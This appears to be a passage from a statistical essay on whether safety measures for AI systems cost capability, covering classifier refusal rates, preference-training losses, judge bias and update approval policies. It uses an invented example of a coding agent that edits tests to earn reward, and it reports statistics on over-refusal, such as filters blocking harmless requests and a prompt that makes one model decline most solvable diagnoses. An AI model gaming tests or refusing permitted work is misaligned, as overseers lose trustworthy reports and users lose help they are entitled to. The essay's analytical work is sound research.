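To reduce crashes, Tetteh and Fleming had an image-reading model judge the car's surroundings during training and give a bonus when the scene matched descriptions of safe driving. In this field, "cost" means a penalty for unsafe events such as collisions, not a loss of capability. They set the cost limit at 25 per episode.

On the race track, the average cost was 45.5 with a model called Qwen2-VL as the judge and 30.5 with a smaller one called CLIP. The three runs with Qwen2-VL had costs of 24.9, 34.0 and 77.7, and those with CLIP had 23.2, 44.2 and 24.1. One bad run accounts for most of the gap. A t-test gives p = 0.46, and the matching 90% interval for the difference runs from roughly −29 to +59. The data therefore can't show which judge is safer, let alone that the two are equally safe. (The setups also differed in how often the judge looked at the scene and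 how the bonus was scaled.)

With so few runs, Tetteh and Fleming also used an exact permutation test, which doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. If the choice of judge made no difference, all 20 ways of assigning the label "Qwen2-VL" to three of the six scores would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these 20 arrangements that give a difference at least as extreme as the observed one. Since the observed arrangement is one of the 20, a one-sided p-value can't be below 1/20.

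| Runs in each group | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 5 and 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With three runs per group, an exact one-sided test cannot give p < 0.05. In an easy driving task with light traffic, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 was 20%, 12% and 10% in the reference runs, and 28%, 50% and 20% in the runs with a bonus from CLIP. The average more than doubled, from 14.0% to 32.7%, but the p-value is 0.10 because each group had a run at 20%.

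The same limit applies to non-inferiority tests. If seed noise has the same distribution in both groups, the researcher can add δ to each score from the intervention group and run the permutation test on the shifted scores. With three runs per group, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, which occurs only if all three shifted scores exceed all three reference scores, so no result could pass at a threshold of 0.025.

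Tetteh and Fleming got quite different results when they trained the same method again. On their hardest driving task, the CLIP bonus reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4%, but the share was 27.6% in a second set of runs with the same settings. On the four seeds that both sets used, the shares differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement. Tetteh and Fleming still think the bonus helped on this task, because the interval over ten seeds excludes zero, but they are uncertain about the size of the effect.

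The choice of reference runs also determined whether the intervention looked harmful or helpful. On the race track, the method with the CLIP bonus exceeded a cost of 100 in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for reference runs with matching training settings and 18.3% for an older set with different settings. The matching runs are the proper reference system, but there were only two of them.

### When a lower training reward is good news

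The training logs from these experiments could mislead readers even more. The logged reward was 48.4 with CLIP as the judge and 0.4 for a version without any bonus. The difference is highly significant by a t-test (p = 0.0006), but it is almost no evidence about driving, because only the first figure includes the bonus.

Tetteh and Fleming report the training reward and the task results separately for another version. Its training reward was 63.8, of which 63.5 came from the bonus and only 0.3 from the race-track task. These policies completed none of the course's seven stages. Anyone looking only at the training reward would have thought the system was doing well.

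Researchers should score both systems with the same reward, leaving out any bonus or penalty that the intervention adds. But even this reward can be the wrong measure if the system has learned to exploit a flaw in it, because an intervention that stops the exploitation would be expected to lower the reward.

Suppose a coding agent is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, and it has learned to edit the tests when it can't solve the problem. An intervention prevents it from editing them. The invented figures below show the share of tasks.

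| | Reference system | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 80% | 64% |
| Rewarded for edited tests | 20% | 0% |
| Really solved | 60% | 64% |

The training reward has fallen by 16 points, so it would fail a non-inferiority test at any reasonable margin. But the share of tasks the agent solves has risen by 4 points, perhaps because it now works on the code instead of the tests. If that share had fallen to 55%, the true loss would have been 5 points, but the training reward would have fallen by 25. An unchanged training reward would be a bad sign here, because the agent could still be cheating.

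The developer should instead test for non-inferiority on the share of tasks really solved, using hidden tests or human review that the agent can't influence. For both systems, a task passed by cheating counts as a failure. It is still useful to report the training reward next to the true success rate, because a change in the gap between them can show whether the intervention stopped the exploitation. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test such a fix, so their results only show how far a training reward can be from success at the task.

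The task's own reward can mislead too. On the hardest driving task, the CLIP bonus raised the average reward, excluding the bonus, from −653 to −468. But 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no collision penalty and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2% in the reference runs, and Tetteh and Fleming suspect that some cars were driving less. Across all their runs on this simulator, the correlation between average reward and average collision penalty was −0.995, so the reward reflected little besides collisions. The intervention could easily pass a non-inferiority test on this reward even if fewer cars reached their destination.

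## What do published claims of cheap safety measures establish?

When safety or preference training makes a model less capable, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. A filter leaves the model unchanged, but it can also make the system less useful by blocking harmless requests. Developers often describe these effects as small or minimal. The evidence for these claims ranges from a single rate with no interval to an equivalence test planned in advance.

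### Nineteen extra refusals in 5,000 conversations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, designed filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks Claude's answer as it appears, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden topics in plain language.

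In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much a version of their classifiers aimed at chemical weapons increases refusals for ordinary users. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, or 19 extra refusals.

Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports this increase but adds that it "was not statistically significant". It also reports a 23.7% increase in computing costs and concludes that the system improves security "with only minimal additional cost".

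The announcement doesn't name a test, but its error bars treat each refusal rate as a separate proportion. If we compare the two rates as independent samples, the result depends on how often Claude refused without the classifiers, so the table shows four possible starting rates. The relevant bound is the upper one because the loss is extra refusals.

| Refusal rate without classifiers | Standard error (points) | p-value for zero increase (two-sided) | Upper bound on the increase (points) |
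|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 2% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.38 |

Whenever the increase isn't significant in this analysis, the data also can't rule out an increase of 0.7 percentage points, or 7,000 extra refusals per million conversations.

When Sharma and colleagues tuned the classifiers, they allowed at most 0.5 points of added false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. That limit is the closest thing to a margin, and if we use it as one, the comparison fails in every row of the table.

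A paired analysis would probably put the increase in refusals beyond reasonable doubt and give a much lower upper bound than the table does. The paper describes one set of 5,000 conversations, so both systems probably faced the same ones. If they did, and if the classifiers can turn an answer into a refusal but never the reverse, then all 19 changes are from an answer to a refusal. In that case, McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.000004, and the exact 90% interval for the increase is about 0.25 to 0.56 percentage points.

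The one-way assumption could fail if Claude wrote a new answer for each system, because chance would then turn a few refusals into answers. But a net increase of 19 refusals would stay significant unless more than about 80 conversations had flipped in total. If the classifiers can only add refusals, every harmless conversation they block reduces helpfulness, and no significance test is needed to show this. The only uncertainty is how often they block harmless conversations.

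Even the paired interval doesn't quite pass at a margin of 0.5 points. If the true increase is 0.38 points, Anthropic would need between 16,000 and 20,000 conversations for an 80% chance of passing. The data support a claim that the classifiers probably add about four refusals per thousand conversations, but not a claim that they add none.

### The same 0.38 points a year later

Anthropic described the 0.38-point figure differently when it introduced a successor in 2026. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists it among the "tradeoffs" of the original system and says that the system made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions, but doesn't mention statistical significance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that the refusals and the extra computation made the original system less practical to deploy.

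This later description fits the evidence better, because 0.38 points was always the best estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Anthropic says that the successor refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop". If the original increase can't be told apart from zero, nobody can know that the successor reduced it by 87%.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. Cunningham and colleagues report the 0.05% as a flag rate from a shadow deployment, which usually means that the classifiers score live conversations without blocking any. A flag rate includes exchanges that Claude would have refused anyway, whereas the 0.38 points counted only the increase in refusals. If anything, this difference makes the successor look worse than it is, because a filter can add a refusal only where it raises a flag.

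Other differences are harder to adjust for. The 0.38 points came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with rules about chemical weapons only. The 0.05% came from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newer work also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues' improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when they applied it to a different constitution, the one from their earlier tests on weapons of mass destruction. The successor therefore probably refuses much less, but the 87% figure compares two different measurements and doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

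A refusal rate also applies to only one version of a filter at one setting. In the original paper, human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals faced automated attacks instead, so the paper does not show that any one system had both the human testers' result and the small increase in refusals.

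### A planned equivalence test

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, planned an equivalence test before collecting most of the data. Yuan knows of no earlier work on this type of preference training whose main capability test was a pre-registered TOST. (A pre-registered plan is one that the researcher fixes in writing before the data exist.)

Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to train a model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An extra term in the training objective kept the chosen answers from becoming less likely. Yuan ran the training with eight seeds, starting each time from the same model, which was also the reference system.

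All three test tasks involve company filings to the US financial regulator, and each has 160 items.

- In extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock symbol, the section of the filing and the date.
- In json, it writes a request to a software tool in a fixed format, with the right tool name and details.
- In router, it assigns a question to one of five categories by printing the category's label.

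The margin was ±5 points. A task counted as equivalent only if its 90% intervals across seeds and across items both lay inside the margin and at least seven of the eight runs changed by no more than 5 points.

| | Extraction | Json | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 97.50% | 98.75% | 93.75% |
| Average score after | 96.95% | 95.23% | 63.59% |
| Difference (points) | −0.55 | −3.52 | −30.16 |
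| 90% interval across seeds | −2.07 to +0.98 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −35.65 to −24.66 |
| 90% interval across items | −1.80 to +0.86 | −5.31 to −1.95 | −34.92 to −25.47 |
| Runs within ±5 points | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Verdict | equivalent | equivalence not shown | not equivalent |

For extraction, the data support a stronger claim than Yuan planned to test. Each interval accounts for only one kind of noise, but adding the two variances gives a rough combined interval of −2.4 to +1.3 points. Extraction would therefore have met a 3-point margin on average, although two of the eight runs lost more than 3 points.

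Router's loss was too large to pass a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin. It ranged from about 17 points in the best run to 45 in the worst, so a developer who trained only once could have badly misjudged it. In some of the failures, the model invented a label from words in the question, such as a label about total revenues in a particular quarter. Invented labels peaked at 19.6% of answers about halfway through training and fell to 10.6% by the end, while valid but wrong labels kept rising and reached 25.8%.

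Json is the most instructive task because a less careful study could easily have reported no loss. Across the eight runs, the model lost 45 correct answers and gained none. The loss was significant by McNemar's test in the three runs that lost seven or more answers, but not in the other five, which lost between three and five each. A developer who had trained the model only once would therefore have had a better than even chance of being able to report "no significant loss", even though the failure rate rose from 1.25% to about 4.8%.

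The planned test avoids this mistake. Both intervals exclude zero, so the training made the model worse at json, and the item interval doesn't exclude a loss of 5 points. The model lost roughly 2 to 5 points. A one-sided non-inferiority test would give the same result as TOST, because only the lower bound fails.

### Why the two json intervals disagree

The seed interval shows how much the average might change if Yuan trained eight more models and tested them on the same 160 items. The item interval shows how much it might change if Yuan tested the same eight models on 160 new items.

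The 45 lost answers came from 17 items, and five of those accounted for 28 of the losses. One item failed in seven of the eight runs, and two others failed in six. Because the same few items failed repeatedly, the runs had fairly similar scores and the seed interval was narrow. But another set of 160 items might contain twice as many such items, or half as many, and the item interval has to allow for that.

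If Yuan had treated all 1,280 results as independent, the interval would have run from about −4.4 to −2.7 points and json would have passed. Grouping the results by item roughly doubles the standard error.

More training runs would barely have helped. If the true loss is the observed 3.5 points, repeating the study with 160 new items would have about a 40% chance of meeting the item condition. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 470 items.

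The result on the third condition was also close. One run lost 6.25 points and another lost exactly 5, and the plan didn't say whether a loss of exactly 5 was inside the margin. Yuan counted it as inside, which put seven of the eight runs within the margin. Counting it as outside would have made json fail this condition too. The choice didn't affect the verdict, but a plan should settle such cases, since losing exactly eight answers out of 160 isn't rare.

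Users might also not notice most of the json losses. In 35 of the 45, the model wrote a valid request with the wrong stock symbol, which could fetch information about the wrong company without causing an error. Only three answers broke the format.

### A collapse caused by the scorer

In a pilot run, the model's extraction ability seemed to collapse about halfway through training. Its score fell from 97.5% before training to 55.0% under a scorer that required exact matches to the reference.

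The model still found the right section of the filing, but it had started to write "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1". Once Yuan changed the scorer to accept both forms, the same answers scored 98.1%, and 69 of the 72 apparent failures disappeared. In the main study, the average score at this stage of training was 61.6% under the strict scorer and 98.8% under the revised one.

The problem had mostly faded by the end of training, when about 9% of extraction answers used the altered form. If the starting model never used that form, a strict scorer would still have shown a loss of about 9 points, enough to change the verdict on extraction to a fail.

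Whether the revised scorer is fairer depends on who uses the output. A person would understand "1", but a program that looks up sections by their exact names might fail, which would be a real loss for its owner. Yuan's result shows that the model can still find the information, but not that developers could replace the old model without changing their software.

Yuan wrote the new scoring rule after seeing the pilot results, which would be a serious weakness if those results had also been the evidence. But Yuan fixed the rule before the main study and didn't change it afterwards, and six of the eight main runs used new seeds. The strict scorer produced a false alarm here, but a scorer that is too lenient can just as easily hide a real loss, so the order of events matters whether a scorer is too strict or too lenient.

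### How far Yuan's results extend

Yuan describes the 5-point margin as "researcher judgment" and doesn't derive it from any outside standard or known consequences of errors. json started at 98.75%, so a loss of 5 points would mean five times as many failures. A developer who builds an automated system on these requests might well want a smaller margin, which json would miss by more than it misses this one.

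The pre-registration has weaknesses that Yuan discloses. Two of the eight seeds repeat pilot runs, so Yuan had already seen most of their results when finalizing the plan. Without those two seeds, the average differences are −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points, and all three verdicts stay the same. The dates on the plan come from Yuan's own records, and the files became public only in October 2026, so outsiders can't confirm that the plan came before the data.

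The preference data also had nothing to do with safety. In 447 of the 647 pairs, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the other 200, the rejected answer used the wrong tool. Learning to refuse dangerous requests might degrade performance more or less than learning these preferences, and we can't tell which from this study.

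The study also doesn't establish why the tasks fared so differently. Yuan suggests that router declined most because its one-label answers look least like the long answers that the training favoured. But extraction may have held up partly because its content was familiar, as at least 81 of its 160 items shared a company and filing section with the training pairs. The study also compares the model with its own earlier state, so any further training might have caused some of the losses, regardless of which preferences were used.

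The training changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, and larger models or more extensive training could behave differently. The result is still useful to developers working with other models because it shows that performance on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another. A developer who had tested only extraction could have passed a well-designed equivalence test and missed a 30-point loss elsewhere.

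### A prompt that cost one model 2 points and another 58

A safety measure can also reduce helpfulness much more in some models than in others. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to list the medical evidence it has and lacks, and to avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment when the information is insufficient. The prompt is meant to reduce unsafe overconfidence, which is definite medical advice that the available information doesn't justify.

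Four models answered the same 300 questions with an ordinary prompt and with the safety prompt, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. Another language model judged them. Unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 21.8 to 27.7 points.

This score can't measure how many correct diagnoses the prompt prevents, because it counts an answer as safe when the model declines to diagnose a case it could have solved. Afrasyab therefore ran a separate comparison on 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information and a known diagnosis. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% of answers, and refusals to diagnose rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

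If every remaining answer was a wrong diagnosis, wrong diagnoses fell from about 7% to about 3%. In 100 cases with enough information, the prompt would have removed about 30 correct diagnoses and four wrong ones.

| Model | Reduction in unsafe overconfidence (points) | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | −7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | −10 |
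| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | −58 |

Afrasyab calls the prompt "near-free" for GPT-5.5 and describes the loss for Claude as modest. The observed losses are consistent with these descriptions, but the study sets no non-inferiority margin for accuracy and reports neither intervals for these changes nor the number of cases for each model. Its minimum detectable effect of 4.2 points at 80% power is for unsafe overconfidence, with 1,200 pairs. With 330 pairs and the same share of flips, it would be about 8 points, and larger still for a single model.

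The four models' changes average about −19 points, but the overall change was −30, so the models can't have contributed equal numbers of cases. Gemini must have supplied between about 42% and 50% of them to produce that overall change, which leaves at most about 190 cases for the other three models together.

If GPT-5.5 had 60 of these cases, its 2-point loss came from a single case. Even if no other answer changed, the exact upper bound on the loss would be about 7.7 points. With 150 cases, three losses and no gains, the bound would be about 5 points. The data therefore don't establish non-inferiority for GPT-5.5 with the prompt at any margin below 5 points, and probably not at 5 either. For Claude, a 7-point loss on 60 cases would be about four lost diagnoses, too few to be significant under McNemar's test.

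The Gemini result doesn't depend on such details. Gemini's share of correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%, and it declined to give a diagnosis in 82% of the cases it had enough information to solve. The large overall loss comes mostly from Gemini, so it is a poor guide to the loss in any of the other three models.

Afrasyab judges the prompt for each model by subtracting the lost accuracy from the safety gain, and finds the result favourable for GPT-5.5 and Claude but unfavourable for Gemini. However, the safety gain and the lost accuracy were measured on different sets of cases, and a missed diagnosis isn't necessarily as harmful as an overconfident one. Afrasyab also describes Gemini's safety gain as small, although at 30 points it was the second largest of the four. Setting an accuracy margin for each use of the model would avoid the need to subtract accuracy from safety.

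The grading adds uncertainty that a larger sample wouldn't remove. When a language model from a different developer judged the same 1,200 pairs, the reduction in unsafe overconfidence was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. A single language model graded the accuracy cases, and Afrasyab treats those results as provisional because no clinician has checked them. Errors that affect both prompts equally would mostly cancel out, but the safety prompt encourages cautious wording, and the grader may have mistaken some correct but cautious diagnoses for refusals to diagnose, which would have overstated the loss of accuracy.

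## When can a passed test still hide a cost?

A non-inferiority test can pass because the safety measure barely lowers capability or reward, or because the comparison couldn't have shown the loss. The confidence interval may look the same in both cases. Trialists call a trial's ability to show a difference its assay sensitivity. Grading more cases won't fix a lack of assay sensitivity if the grader mistakes cautious diagnoses for refusals, because it will keep making the same mistake.

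The standard account is in ICH E10, a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that a trial without assay sensitivity will fail to show that a new drug is better, but may pass an ineffective drug as non-inferior. Finding a difference shows that a trial was sensitive enough, whereas passing a non-inferiority trial provides no such direct evidence. EMA, the European regulator, still refers trialists to ICH E10 in its draft guideline on non-inferiority.

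Trialists therefore rely on indirect evidence. Similar past trials must have reliably distinguished effective drugs from placebos, and the new trial must closely follow their design. Effective antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so if two antidepressants do equally well in a trial, it may be that neither worked.

The FDA guideline also treats an unusually high or low cure rate for the established drug as a warning sign. The same check works for benchmarks. If the reference system normally solves 86% of the tasks but solves only 70% during the comparison, a broken tool or a short time limit may be lowering both systems' scores.

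### Scoring errors shrink the loss

Suppose a scorer reverses each verdict with probability e, regardless of which system gave the answer. A system that truly solves a share s of the tasks will get an average score of

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = e + (1 − 2e)s.

The first e is the same for both systems, so it cancels when we subtract, leaving an average observed difference of (1 − 2e)Δ. On average, a 3-point loss appears as 2.4 points if e is 10% and as 1.8 points if e is 20%. If e is 50%, the verdicts are random and the observed difference averages zero.

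More tasks make this problem worse. The table assumes a true loss of 3 points, a margin of 3 points, a true flip rate of 10% and e = 10%. With an accurate scorer, this intervention would pass 5% of the time in every row.

| Tasks | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 86% |

Random scoring errors also create extra flips, which widen the interval, so the intervention will usually fail the test on a small benchmark anyway. On a large benchmark, the interval narrows around a loss of 2.4 points, which is inside the margin.

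If the developer knows e, it can correct for this by comparing the lower bound with −(1 − 2e)δ instead of −δ, which turns a 3-point margin into a 2.4-point one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rates from answers that humans have also graded, and allows the two kinds of error to have different rates. If the scorer accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones, the measured loss is the true loss multiplied by 1 − a − r. The paper's example judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it would show a 3-point loss as 1.8 points.

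Human grading also adds uncertainty. In one calculation for this judge, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human-graded answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide for a single system's score, even with unlimited test questions. A difference between two systems is easier to correct because errors in the estimated rates partly cancel, but this works only if the scorer makes mistakes equally often on both systems' answers.

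### Scorers that favour one system

A safety intervention may change how answers sound as well as whether they are right. Suppose the reference system solves 86% of tasks and the system with the intervention solves 83%. The scorer accepts 95% of right answers from both systems. It also accepts 20% of the reference system's wrong answers and 35% of the other system's, perhaps because those sound more careful. The observed scores are then 84.5% and 84.8%, so a real loss of 3 points is measured as a gain of 0.3 points.

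Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger reversal between two real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge model scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen and another scored it 11.5 points lower, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were especially bad at recognising Gemma's wrong answers, but their scores were still too low for Gemma and too high for Qwen.

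Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, giving deficits of 33.0 and 21.8 points. A method that used human-checked answers from each model separately correctly showed Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. When a judge is this poor, the developer needs to improve the judge more than the correction method.

On maths questions the two models were almost equally accurate, but both judges' scores showed a significant deficit of about 4 points for Gemma. The check for unequal judging had looked fairly reassuring, because the interval for the gap in judge quality included zero. Fiedler treats such checks as warning signals, not as proof that a shared correction is safe. Treating them as proof would repeat the mistake of reading "no significant difference" as "no difference", this time about the judges.

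The bias may well be smaller when a developer compares a model with a filtered version of itself, since most answers will be the same. After safety training, though, the developer should have people check answers from both systems, ideally without knowing which system produced each one.

### Easy tasks, impossible tasks and averages

A benchmark that scores every answer correctly can also hide a loss. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks, and the systems with and without the intervention both always solve 800 of them. On the other 200, the system with the intervention fails 25 tasks that the other solves, and solves 5 that the other fails. The net loss of 20 tasks is 10% of those 200 but only 2% of the whole benchmark.

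| Tasks analysed | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Lower bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
| The 200 that could change | −10.0 | 2.6 | −14.4 |

The observed loss is the loss on the tasks that can change, multiplied by their share of the benchmark. Here, a 10-point loss on those tasks becomes a 2-point loss overall, and the intervention passes at a margin of 3 points. The easy tasks also reduce the standard error, because their results never change.

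The 2-point figure is correct for users whose mix of easy and hard tasks matches the benchmark's. It is misleading for users with harder tasks, who may care the most about capability.

Tasks that neither system can solve dilute a loss in the same way, and with enough of them the test becomes impossible to fail. If the reference system solves only 2% of a benchmark, an intervention that completely destroyed the ability would lower the score by 2 percentage points and could pass with a margin of 3.

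A model can score far above zero just by guessing. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) studies a model compressed so heavily that each weight takes one of three values. Its raw accuracy looked strong on three benchmarks, although it gave the same answer every time. If 68% of the correct answers in a test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 68%, so a reference system that scores 70% can lose only 2 points before it does no better than that model. The paper therefore counts a capability only if accuracy clearly beats both guessing and always giving the most common answer. It also requires better-than-chance balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each type of answer.

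Harder tasks help when the benchmark is too easy to show a loss. A task that the reference system solves about half the time leaves room for performance to fall, but its result also changes more often between runs, so the developer needs more tasks to test the same margin. The developer should choose these tasks using runs separate from those in the test.

Averaging over skills can hide an even larger loss. The 30-point router loss in Yuan's study would lower the average of 20 equally weighted tasks by only 1.5 points if nothing else changed, and small gains on a few other tasks could cancel that drop. The compressed model kept an average of 77.1% of the original's performance across ten benchmarks, but the losses were uneven, so the average is a poor estimate of its performance on any one benchmark.

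Reporting results by task type exposes such losses but requires more tasks. At a 10% flip rate, testing 20 skills separately with a 5-point margin takes about 5,000 tasks in total. If the developer can accept a 10-point margin for each skill, the total falls to about 1,200. The developer also has to choose the right categories, because a loss that occurs only in long conversations won't stand out in results sorted by subject.

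### Weeks of testing and a 3% drop

Anthropic had several such problems in early 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, shows how a change that lowers quality can pass ordinary testing, although the changes weren't safety measures and the company doesn't describe any formal non-inferiority test.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to give long answers, so Anthropic added a standing instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words and text between tool calls under about 25. Several weeks of internal tests found no regressions, and the company released the change on 16 April. While investigating complaints about quality, it then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction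 on 20 April.

The post doesn't give an interval for the drop or the number of tasks, and with enough evaluations, one will eventually fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop. If the drop was real, the first set of evaluations had too few of the affected tasks, or none.

Another change was supposed to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session could not have revealed this bug, however many tasks it included.

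Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes these instructions. It will also gradually release any change that might reduce capability, and allow more time for problems to appear. Gradual release can reveal losses on tasks that nobody thought to test, although some users will experience those losses before they are found.

### A model that the test must catch

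Clinical researchers can test assay sensitivity directly by giving a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to show a difference, so its comparison of the two active drugs is more informative. A developer can run the same check with a positive control, a deliberately weakened version of the reference system.

The weakened system should show a statistically significant loss. Failing the non-inferiority test isn't enough, because almost any system fails it when the comparison is very noisy. The loss should also be close to the margin, since a test that detects a 40-point loss may still miss a 3-point one.

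How the developer weakens the system determines what the control can check. Replacing a random 3.5% of its right answers with wrong ones would lower a score of 86% by about 3 points, which tests whether the scorer detects the drop. But this affects easy and hard tasks alike, so the score would drop even on a benchmark that was far too easy. Giving the model less time to reason would mainly affect harder tasks, so it also tests whether the benchmark's tasks are hard enough, but the developer then doesn't know exactly how large the loss should be. Using both kinds of control is safer.

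Several 2026 papers plant known faults to check audits, judges and reliability scores, but not to support claims that a safety measure barely reduces capability or reward. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) comes closest to testing a weakened model. It introduced five faults into an agent, including poorer reasoning, broken tool calls and interrupted tasks. The overall reliability score fell each time, but only by 6.8 to 18.2 points, while some of its component measures fell by 65 to 90 points. The experiment shows that the overall score responds to serious faults, but not that it would respond to a slight decline.

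Subtle faults can be much harder to detect. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted errors in documents and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model was worst at finding the most plausible errors. The study used one model and one scored run per condition, but its result is a good reason not to rely on crude controls.

A control that works for one model may also fail for another. *CleanScore* (2026) trained small models on questions from a test to see whether an audit would detect the unfair advantage. The effect, compared with training on similar but unrelated questions, was clear in only one of the two model families, where nine of ten seeds went in the expected direction. Training on reworded questions produced no positive effect in either family.

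A negative control checks for false alarms. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses two kinds of edit to test a model that judges research proposals. One introduces a subtle defect, and the other rewrites the same passage without making it worse. The model rated all 120 comparisons with the harmless rewrites as ties, so a bias against rewritten text couldn't explain a preference for the original over the defective version. A developer could also use harmless rewrites to check whether a scorer penalises the cautious style of a safety-trained model.

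### Ten small losses

Even a sensitive test can allow a large loss to build up over several changes, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Suppose the margin is 2 points, the standard error is 0.3, and each change lowers the score by 1 point. If the developer compares each version with the one before, a change passes about 95% of the time. There is about a 62% chance that ten changes in a row all pass, and the system would then have lost 10 points.

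Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in software that learns from data, such as programs that look for signs of disease in scans. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, and Feng and colleagues asked what those rules should be. They judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was non-inferior within a 5-point margin on both measures and better on at least one.

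They simulated several approval policies. One tests each update against the latest approved version, and another tests it against the original. A third, which they designed, tests each update against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of 15 time points.

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each update. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the average specificity of the final approved version. The results for sensitivity were very similar.

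| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Test against all approved versions | 78.1% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, testing against the latest version allowed about nine updates and a total loss of roughly 7 points on both measures, more than the margin. Requiring an improvement on one measure didn't prevent this, because each update could undo part of an earlier one's gain. Testing against the original limited the decline, but it worked poorly in the second simulation, where the software had become so much better than the original that updates could lose most of the improvement and still pass.

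The same thing can happen to a general AI system. In these invented examples, the margin is 2 points and there is enough data to measure each difference precisely.

| Original score | Latest score | Proposed score | Against the latest version | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 71 | 70 | passes | fails |
| 70 | 80 | 69 | fails | passes |

Testing against all approved versions catches both, but this stricter policy also delays good updates. In a third simulation, the manufacturer kept retraining a model on more data. Specificity over the whole period averaged 85.8% when updates were tested against all approved versions, 87.9% when they were tested only against the latest version, and 92.8% when every update was approved.

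The policy can also fail when conditions change. In a simulation where the ranking of versions changed over time, the policy ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the original version. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and use an automatic rule for the updates in between. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval methods for changing conditions, because the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

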